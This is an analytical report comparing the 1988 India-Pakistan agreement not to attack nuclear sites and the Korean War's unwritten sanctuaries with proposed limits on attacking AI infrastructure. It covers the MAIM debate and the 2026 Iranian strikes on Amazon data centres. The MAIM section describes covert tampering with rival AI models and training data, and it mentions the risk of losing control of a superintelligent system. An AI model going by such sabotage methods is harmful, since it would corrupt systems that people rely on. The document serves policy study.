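The firing ban on the LAC restricts which weapons Indian and Chinese troops can use. India also has an agreement about targets with Pakistan, its other nuclear-armed neighbour. In 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and nobody has since confirmed a deliberate attack on one by either side.

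The agreement between India and Pakistan grew out of fear of a surprise air raid. In June 1981, Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Pakistan was enriching uranium near Islamabad, and over the next few years it received intelligence reports that India might launch a similar attack on its plant, perhaps with Israeli help. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, writes that at a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer any such raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India was also worried, because the United States had sold Pakistan F-16 aircraft that could attack Indian reactors.

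On 17 December 1985 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their officials needed three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India feared that Pakistan would use them to introduce inspections, and Pakistan eventually dropped the clause. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988.

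### The text and the lists

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reprints the agreement, which has three articles. Article I forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It also forbids encouraging such an action or taking part indirectly, so India could not lawfully help Israel bomb a Pakistani nuclear plant.

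The India–Pakistan agreement defines an installation broadly. The definition covers power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel, and any other installation holding "fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials in any form". It also includes any store with a significant quantity of radioactive material. The text does not limit protection to civilian sites, although the Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* describes it that way. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make material for bombs, and a warhead store seems to fit the definition too.

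The ban covers any means of attack, including bombs and commando raids. It presumably also covers a computer virus that wrecks machinery, though Mehmood would like the two governments to say so explicitly. The words "aimed at" exclude accidents.

Under Article II, each country must give the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear installations every 1 January and whenever anything changes. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the agreement entered into force on 27 January 1991 and the two countries first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts the exchange of 1 January 2026 as the 35th in a row. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) notes that it went ahead even though relations had been frozen since the two countries fought in May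 2025.

The agreement provides for no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties. Akhtar and Neog (2024) point out in *Through the Sands of Time* that outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments' lists are complete, because the lists are secret. A week after the first exchange, unnamed Pakistani sources told a news agency that India had left out some important sites. Neither government confirmed this. Mehmood argues that leaving sites out would be allowed anyway, because Article II lets each country decide what to list. This reading fits poorly with the wording, which requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and makes no exceptions. But he may well be right about how the two governments treat the article, since neither has ever publicly accused the other of breaking it.

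Mehmood also thinks it is an open question whether a country may attack a site that is missing from the list. A plain reading of Article I forbids it, because the article protects every installation that fits the definition, without mentioning the lists. But an air force cannot deliberately spare a site it does not know about.

The only publicly available lists are from 1999. They give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds, and a minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres. Mehmood also allows for how loosely each point marks its site, and estimates that an entry places an installation within a circle three to six kilometres in radius. The larger circle covers 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the two countries gave the coordinates of a nearby town instead.

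This vagueness is a good answer to critics who fear that the lists could help an enemy plan a surprise attack, but it also makes the lists less useful for preventing accidents. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces program the coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid. He offers no evidence for this, and it could work only crudely with circles that large.

### Kargil, Balakot and Kirana Hills

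India and Pakistan have fought three times since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but the first two conflicts did little to test the agreement. In the Kargil war of 1999, they fought over mountain positions in Kashmir, and Indian aircraft had orders to stay on India's side of the ceasefire line. In February 2019, India bombed what it called a militant camp near Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan replied with an air raid the next day. Mehmood finds no confirmed plan to attack a nuclear site in either conflict. The fighting was so limited that neither side had much reason to plan such an attack.

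Early on 28 May 1998, the day of Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its foreign ministry summoned the Indian envoy. The ministry cited intelligence reports of a coming attack on Pakistan's nuclear sites and warned India of the consequences. The Indian foreign ministry replied that India stood by its treaty obligations, including the 1988 agreement, and Israel sent reassurances through the United States. After ten years, the agreement had evidently not convinced Pakistan that it was safe, but India could readily cite it to deny the accusation.

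The fighting of 7–10 May 2025 was a much harder test, because India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. One was at Sargodha, about ten kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely thought to have an underground nuclear store. Pictures of smoke over the hills led to speculation on social media that India had bombed the store. On 12 May Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, told reporters, "We have not hit Kirana Hills," after thanking his questioner for telling him that the hills held nuclear installations, according to The Wire. The International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025).

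In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, suggested that an Indian drone had caused the smoke unintentionally. He said that before the strikes on Sargodha, India had sent in loitering munitions, drones that circle in search of a target and dive on to it, to look for radars. They could stay up for about two hours, and one that found nothing would have had to come down somewhere. The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It must have come and hit one of those hills." Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected this and said that the fighting had compromised no strategic asset.

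NDTV's headline, *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026), went further than Chauhan, who spoke of a hill and was offering a possible reason for the smoke. If he is right, India still kept to the agreement, because nobody aimed the drone at a nuclear installation.

The two governments' denials are not strong evidence on their own. Confirming a strike would have required India to admit breaking a treaty, and Pakistan to admit that its store was exposed and then decide how to respond. The absence of a radiation leak does not rule out a hit on the hillside either. Still, nobody has produced good evidence of a deliberate strike.

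India's restraint is more striking given what it was willing to hit. On the morning of 10 May, after Pakistan had telephoned to ask for talks, the air chief asked Chauhan whether he should still strike Sargodha. According to The Week (2026), Chauhan told him to go ahead because India had decided in advance that it would strike last. By India's account, it still did not target the hills ten kilometres from Sargodha.

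The 1988 agreement may not be the reason for this. Toby Dalton, an American specialist on nuclear policy, considers it largely symbolic now that both countries have nuclear weapons and satellite images, and thinks deterrence protects the sites. Mehmood replies that satellites can miss or misread things and that their images cannot replace a promise. He also argues that, because of the agreement, military commanders would need the government's permission to attack a nuclear site.

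Dalton seems right about the main cause, since an attack on Pakistan's warheads would risk a nuclear reply whether or not a treaty forbade it. But a targeting officer would need the agreement, not just fear of retaliation, to know whether a fuel plant or a research reactor is also off limits.

### The unwritten sanctuaries of the Korean War

Both sides in the Korean War of 1950–53 left important targets alone, although the United States and the Soviet Union signed nothing like the 1988 agreement during the war. An American-led United Nations force was defending South Korea against the North. China joined the North's side in October 1950, and the Soviet Union supplied both China and North Korea. The United States and the Soviet Union each had atomic bombs.

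In the passages that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling lists what each side spared. American aircraft did not bomb China, across the Yalu River. The communist side did not attack American bases in Japan, and it attacked American ships at sea only with guns on the shore. He writes that it also did not bomb anything in South Korea, even the vital port area of Pusan. He exaggerates a little, because North Korean light aircraft made small night raids around Seoul. The communist side may also have been unable to make some attacks, because American bombers kept wrecking the North Korean airfields that short-range aircraft needed to reach the south.

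Neither side explicitly proposed these limits to the other. Schelling thought each side learned them by watching what the other did, which left "little room for fine print". The Yalu was a natural focal point because it was both a river and a national border, so a Chinese officer could see where American bombers turned back and understand why.

The American restraint was also conditional. In early 1951 the State Department wanted to reassure the French prime minister, René Pleven, that the United States did not intend to extend the war to China. According to the US Army history reproduced by Korean War Online, the department thought he should also know that the United States would bomb bases in Manchuria, the part of China across the Yalu, if aircraft from those bases made large-scale attacks on UN troops. Communist jets took off from Manchuria throughout the war, but they mostly fought American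 aircraft over North Korea and never mounted a major attack on the troops.

The limits survived some violations. In October 1950 two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. The United States admitted the mistake, expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate. American fighter pilots also chased enemy jets across the Yalu, often against orders. Both kinds of violation were probably easier to tolerate because neither looked like the start of a bombing campaign against China or the Soviet Union.

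Soviet pilots flew for the communist side in the Korean War. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, reviews a book on the subject by the political scientist Austin Carson. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1951–52 that their country was in a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The Soviet government hid its pilots' involvement, and the American government also kept it secret after finding out.

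Soviet pilots broke a limit on who could fight, since the two superpowers were supposed to stay out of direct combat with each other. Keeping the pilots' role secret helped protect the limit on targets. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots based in China were killing American airmen, US leaders would have found it much harder to leave those bases alone.

Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) that secrecy creates a "backstage", where rivals can exceed the limits of a war without setting off public pressure to escalate. Each government also learns from the other's silence, because a state that sends pilots in secret shows that it cares enough to fight but wants to avoid an open challenge.

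Winter-Levy thinks Carson says too little about how hard it has become to hide such things, now that anyone can buy satellite images and most witnesses carry a phone. The rumours about Kirana Hills support his point, since they had spread so widely by 12 May that Bharti had to answer them in public. But Carson's idea does not require complete secrecy, because a government is under less pressure to respond to something everyone suspects if it does not admit that it happened. Pakistan's denial that anything important was hit may have had this effect, whatever the truth about the smoke.

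### Why these targets and not others

In both cases, the spared targets were easy to identify. In Korea, a pilot only needed to know which side of the border he was on. Nuclear installations are more varied, but there are few of them, and an enrichment plant is hard to mistake for a factory that supplies the army.

In each case, both sides also had similar targets to lose. India could strike near Islamabad, and Pakistan could strike near Mumbai. American aircraft could reach the Manchurian airfields, and Soviet or Chinese bombers could at least threaten Japan and Pusan.

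The two cases differ in how much an attacker stood to gain. Bombing an enrichment plant would have made no difference to four days of fighting in 2025, because its product goes into weapons built much later. The Manchurian airfields and the port of Pusan mattered a great deal to the war in Korea, and General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN force until April 1951, wanted to attack the Manchurian bases. In the repeated game used earlier to model the no-firing rule, this means that T, the payoff for breaking the rule alone, was high. The rule could still hold because P, the outcome if both sides broke it, might have been a world war. Rivals can therefore spare a target more easily if it has little military value, but they may also spare a valuable one if they fear the consequences of attacking it enough.

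Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a month after the fighting between India and Pakistan. Israel struck first, on 13 June, and on 22 June American bombers and missiles hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. These sites were as easy to identify as any nuclear site in South Asia, but destroying them was a main purpose of the war, and Iran could do far less damage in return. Israel has its own nuclear reactor at Dimona, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and much weaker air power to deter an attack.

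| Target | Easy to name? | Value of destroying it in that war | Could the other side reply in kind? | Did it escape attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian and Pakistani nuclear sites, 1999–2025 | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes, apart from a possible stray drone |
| Bases in China and Japan, and the port of Pusan, 1950–53 | Yes | High | Yes, though the communist side had fewer means | Largely |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Yes | High, a main aim of the war | Barely | No |

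International law gave the Iranian sites weaker protection than the 1988 agreement gives Indian and Pakistani ones. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, has a special rule for works whose destruction could release dangerous forces. Akhtar and Neog note that among nuclear sites it covers only power stations, and that even these can lose their protection in some circumstances. Natanz and Fordow are enrichment plants, so this rule does not cover them. More general laws of war still apply, but they leave much more room for argument than a flat ban.

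Countries had attacked nuclear facilities many times before. Mehmood lists Allied raids on heavy-water plants in occupied Norway, Iranian and Israeli attacks on Iraqi reactors, American bombing of Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991, and an Israeli strike on Syria in 2007. In early 2022 Russian forces attacked and occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station while it was operating. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, which supports Dalton's view that deterrence, more than their treaty, has kept India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear facilities.

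Having similar targets is not enough to stop rivals from attacking them either. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's nuclear facilities during their war in the 1980s. Neither had nuclear weapons, and most of the facilities were unfinished, so neither risked nuclear retaliation or much contamination.

In January 1994 and October 1998, India proposed adding cities and economic centres to the list of protected targets. Pakistan refused both times. In 1994 it answered that India should first pull back the troops, long-range artillery, missiles and strike aircraft that threatened Pakistan's cities. Mehmood explains that Pakistan has much weaker conventional forces than India and many of its cities lie close to the border, so it relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation against Indian cities to deter an invasion. India's promise to spare Pakistan's cities in return would have protected Pakistan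 less than the threat it would have given up.

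## What limits on attacking AI infrastructure have been proposed?

India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but no two states are known to have a similar agreement about data centres. The best-known proposal assumes that rivals will threaten each other's AI projects, and is meant to keep the resulting attacks under control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

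### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

The paper's argument concerns superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons no rival could match, or find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. A rival that let such a project finish would risk its own survival in either case, so it has a strong reason to wreck the project first.

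In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage would work. They say a leading AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

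MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack before its rival had attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts led to the bombing of June 2025, which makes them a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to limit such attacks. The threat of return fire helps to enforce the limit on shooting along the LAC, but MAIM uses the threat of attack to enforce a limit on building AI, so any limit on the attacks themselves needs some other support.

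### The escalation ladder and the facilities to spare

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with the AI model or its training data, so that the finished system performs badly and nobody is sure why.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling, for example, or a power plant that supplies it.
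4. **Physical strikes.** Missiles or other weapons hit the data centres.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes "likely unnecessary" but do not rule them out. The ladder therefore ranks means of attack by preference but, unlike a weapon rule, does not ban any.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to make this situation more stable. Rivals should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that a minor act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They should also accept inspections or other forms of transparency, so that each can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Finally, they should reach an understanding not to harden their AI sites against attack,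 because a rival might take a heavily protected site as a sign that its owner was about to rush to build superintelligence.

The paper proposes that states spare only data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", such as chatbots. This exemption depends on transparency, because an attacker has to know what a data centre is doing before deciding to spare it. A site where a state is trying to build superintelligence gets no protection. Putting such a site in the desert means a strike would kill fewer people, which may make states more willing to consider one. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear facilities is much broader within its field, since it also protects the plants that a rival has most reason to fear.

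### What would trigger an attack?

In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, objected that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. They argued that each side would watch the other's progress with near-paranoia, never sure whether the critical moment had come. Mazarr repeated the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in February 2026 and quoted the commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

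Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the original paper does name a threshold, which it calls an intelligence recursion. An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds even this line fuzzy. His review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country could add computing power and lengthen its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. His point fits Schelling's argument about focal points. On paper, "fully autonomous" differs in kind from "assisted", much as "no guns" differs from "few guns", but a foreign intelligence agency would see AI doing a growing share of the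 work and would have to guess when that work no longer depended on people.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years. They add that if those projections are wrong, transparency would let states agree on earlier thresholds with more room for error.

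Their more general reply is that a threat does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

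These examples are fair evidence that vague threats can deter, but much weaker evidence that vagueness helps keep an attack limited. Once a state has begun to sabotage its rival, the rival needs to know where the sabotage will stop, and ambiguity makes that harder to judge.

### Could a rival tell which data centres are dangerous?

Jason Ross Arnold's article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the United States and China cannot see each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much as more hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. Many laboratories also make progress at once, and it may come in bursts that end before anyone has analysed them.

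Arnold gives an example in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and mistakenly concludes that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates, starting a conflict. But a country that missed a real breakthrough could lose its independence, so a frightened government would be tempted to attack on weak evidence.

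More spying might not help. A side that copies files to find out how far along its rival is can also use them to catch up, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft. Either side could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence for it, arguing that states would fear each other's secret projects even if nobody had written about MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. They mention technology to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and say later research on these is promising but at an early stage.

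The first part of this reply is right but does not answer Arnold's point about the exemption. He doubts that either government would distinguish consumer data centres from dangerous ones accurately and in time. Until inspections exist, the safety of the only facilities that the MAIM paper would exempt depends on the attacker having good intelligence. Threats also might not lead to inspections, since a government that feared sabotage might prefer to show its rival as little as possible.

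### Would a limited attack stay limited?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks both fail, a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project will have only missiles left. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field. They expect important AI projects to become much more secure, partly because AI systems can find and fix weaknesses in their own defences. They also point out that few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving countries with skilled hackers.

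In the case they describe, one country wrongly believes that its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. It considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk nuclear escalation. They also warn that MAIM requires leaders on both sides to already think that advanced AI could be catastrophic or decisive, and to know that the other side thinks so too. A leader who did not share that view might see the destruction of a data centre as unprovoked aggression.

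Delaney also thinks a rival could see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. His list of possible attacks goes well beyond the original ladder. It runs from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage through assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and tactical nuclear weapons to a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. He considers the later items much less likely than the earlier ones.

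Delaney puts numbers on his view, using China as the attacker for simplicity:

| Claim | His probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China mounts attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and nobody has data to test them. But they suggest that even someone who finds MAIM fairly plausible can see a substantial risk that it would lead to a confrontation neither side could easily stop.

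Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and that sabotage is a proportionate defence. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the stakes. Delaney reports the counter-argument that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules of international conduct. The 2026 strikes on Amazon facilities have made that claim harder to defend.

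They also argue that the escalation ladder reduces the risk of misreading. A state would begin with minor interference, from which the rival would learn that it had crossed a line if other communication had failed. The unwritten limits of the Korean War emerged in much the same way. But covert sabotage works best when the victim blames a software fault, and a victim that does not know it was attacked cannot learn that it crossed a line. The attacker could explain itself privately afterwards, but this would reveal its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. That may be so, but an attack can serve as a warning only if the victim has some idea who carried it out.

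Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether. They say that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and that they cannot determine which danger is greater. They think any benefit from deterrence would be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

### Should AI sites be easy or hard to attack?

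The dispute over escalation leads to opposite advice about defences. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. A worried rival has less reason to use missiles if its hackers can still get in. However, the same weaknesses would also help anyone who wanted to steal the technology.

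Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure. He argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, and that MAIM reverses this by leaving both sides open to attack. He also doubts that MAIM's threat is believable, because neither side could hit hundreds of the other's AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Delaney lists the counterpoint that computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Both claims can be true, because an attacker could delay one leading project by hitting a few buildings but would need to hit far more to cripple a country's AI industry.

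Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), develop the case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They also draw on the Cold War, and propose making the AI industry robust enough that attacks on it would achieve little. Unlike MAIM, their strategy aims to avoid disrupting American progress in AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors identified the weakness of this approach. A country may build bunkers for its data centres only to protect them, but its rival cannot be sure of that and may strike before the bunkers are finished.

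### Promises not to attack, and promises not to dominate

Mazarr's essay comes closest in this debate to proposing a non-attack pledge. He suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's progress in AI. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine and back it with greater transparency. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little, so he would combine them with better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, continued investment so that the United States does not fall far behind, and the protective measures described above.

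His proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives either side a compelling reason to strike. If he is wrong about that, leaders would be under the most pressure to break the pledge when they had the least time to think. The pledge also concerns only attacks meant to halt a rival's progress, so it would not obviously cover a missile fired at a data centre because the centre was helping an army in a war over Taiwan.

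Another way to prevent attacks is to reduce the fear behind them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise would restrict how the United States uses its AI and would not directly limit attacks. But if rivals believed the promise, they would have less to gain from bombing a data centre.

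But an aggressive government would make the same promise. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth W to the United States, whatever its intentions, and that an aggressive American government would gain a further G by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would spend up to W on a gesture that prevented the attack, while an aggressive one would spend up to W + G. The aggressive government would therefore be willing to copy any gesture that the restrained one would pay for, and rivals would learn nothing from it. So Patell and Guest think that spending money would not be enough to show good faith.

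A better approach would make the promise costly to break. The United States could, for instance, place assets in escrow and lose them if it used AI to threaten a rival's survival. The deposit would have to be worth more than the United States could gain by breaking the promise, which could be an enormous amount. Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave, though developers cannot yet make AI systems follow such instructions reliably. Even a sincere promise may not bind the next president.

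They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Rivals may doubt that AI could bring total dominance, that the United States would achieve it first, or that it would abuse its position if it did. Modest reassurance might then be enough to dissuade a hesitant government from war. That seems reasonable, and most governments probably have such doubts.

### Rules for targeting, and threats to respond

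In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, come closer to proposing a rule on targets. They note that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and they ask whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if an army relied on their systems. They urge governments to develop norms and agreements on "the legality and ethics of targeting AI infrastructure in warfare", together with confidence-building measures for military AI. They do not say which facilities such an agreement should protect.

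For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. The United States has not said how it would respond to such acts, and no government office is in charge of deciding.

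One proposal calls for a detailed internal policy, mostly secret, and a short public statement that leaves some room for interpretation. Responses should be in proportion to the harm, so the theft of an AI model and the sabotage of a data centre need not bring the same response. These could include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The proposal also warns that publicly naming AI facilities as vital assets could tell enemies what to attack.

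Such a policy could help limit a conflict by making the American response more predictable. But the United States would only be stating how it would respond to attacks on its own facilities, without committing to spare anyone else's. A rival might see the policy as protection for an American bid for dominance.

### What governments and the Red Cross have said

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have publicly promised not to attack another country's data centres. The United States and China have also been reluctant to sign much weaker texts on military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, and both the United States and China declined (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

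In 2015, United Nations government experts drew up 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and all member states later reaffirmed them. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, they include protecting critical infrastructure. The norms are voluntary and deal with cyber operations, so they don't cover a missile strike on a data centre.

A new UN forum on these questions, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used the occasion to call for better protection of civilian digital infrastructure, including data centres that military operations may put at risk, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian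 Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warned that during wars, cyber and physical attacks threaten the infrastructure that keeps the internet running, including data centres, undersea cables and satellite networks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is mainly concerned about the civilians who depend on these services. In its statement to the forum, it asked states to focus on the legal limits for cyber operations that cause no physical damage, such as those that destroy data. Those limits could cover some of the covert sabotage on the MAIM ladder, but the statement does not single out facilities that train AI.

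Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians, which complicates any promise to spare civilian data centres. *Clouds of war*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether the data in a shared facility could be a lawful military target, in which case an enemy might attack part of the building to destroy the data. Staff are normally protected as civilians but could lose that protection if they took a direct part in the fighting.

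## What did the 2026 attacks on data centres show about existing limits?

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. This was probably the first time that a state at war had deliberately bombed commercial data centres. No rule or custom stopped Iran, but the attacks are a poor guide to how two nuclear-armed states would treat each other's data centres.

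The war had begun the day before, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries, several of which host American bases.

### The attacks and the evidence for them

| Date in 2026 | Place | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Drones hit two AWS data centres | Strong: Amazon confirmed it |
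| 1 March | Bahrain | A drone landed near an AWS data centre and damaged it | Strong for the damage, but it is unclear whether Iran aimed at the site |
| 11 March | Tehran | A missile hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah | Thin: one newspaper report, attacker unconfirmed |
| By 24 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupted AWS again | Amazon confirmed the disruption but not a hit |
| 1 April | Bahrain | Iran struck an AWS site and started a fire | Fairly strong |
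| 2 April | Dubai | Iran attacked an Oracle data centre | Weak: Iran claimed it and the UAE denied it |
| 21 July | Bahrain | Cruise missiles hit two AWS sites | Fairly strong for damage, weak for Iran's claim of destruction |

Accounts differ on the time of the UAE strikes on 1 March. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* and *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, both put them before dawn. But AWS reported that objects struck the first site at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4.30 p.m. in the UAE. The earlier time may come from mistaking Pacific time for local time.

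Around 60 AWS services went down that day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that people in the region lost access to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

The damage spread so widely because the strikes defeated the usual backup arrangement. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres located some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, the others take over. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, quotes a computing professor who warned that losing several data centres at once could leave too little capacity for all the work. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the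 three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who kept all their copies in the UAE could therefore lose the original and the backup together.

AWS at first reported progress with repairs. By 30 April it expected the work to take several months and had suspended billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026) adds in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

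Several pieces of evidence point to an April attack in Bahrain. The Financial Times reported a strike, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed one. Bahrain's interior ministry said that Iranian aggression had caused a fire at a company's facility, according to *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat*. The next day Kong, a software company that rents computing from AWS, told customers that its Middle East service was down indefinitely. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) attributes the outage to the loss of AWS data centres. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, but a second Bahrain zone failed that month and took the whole region offline.

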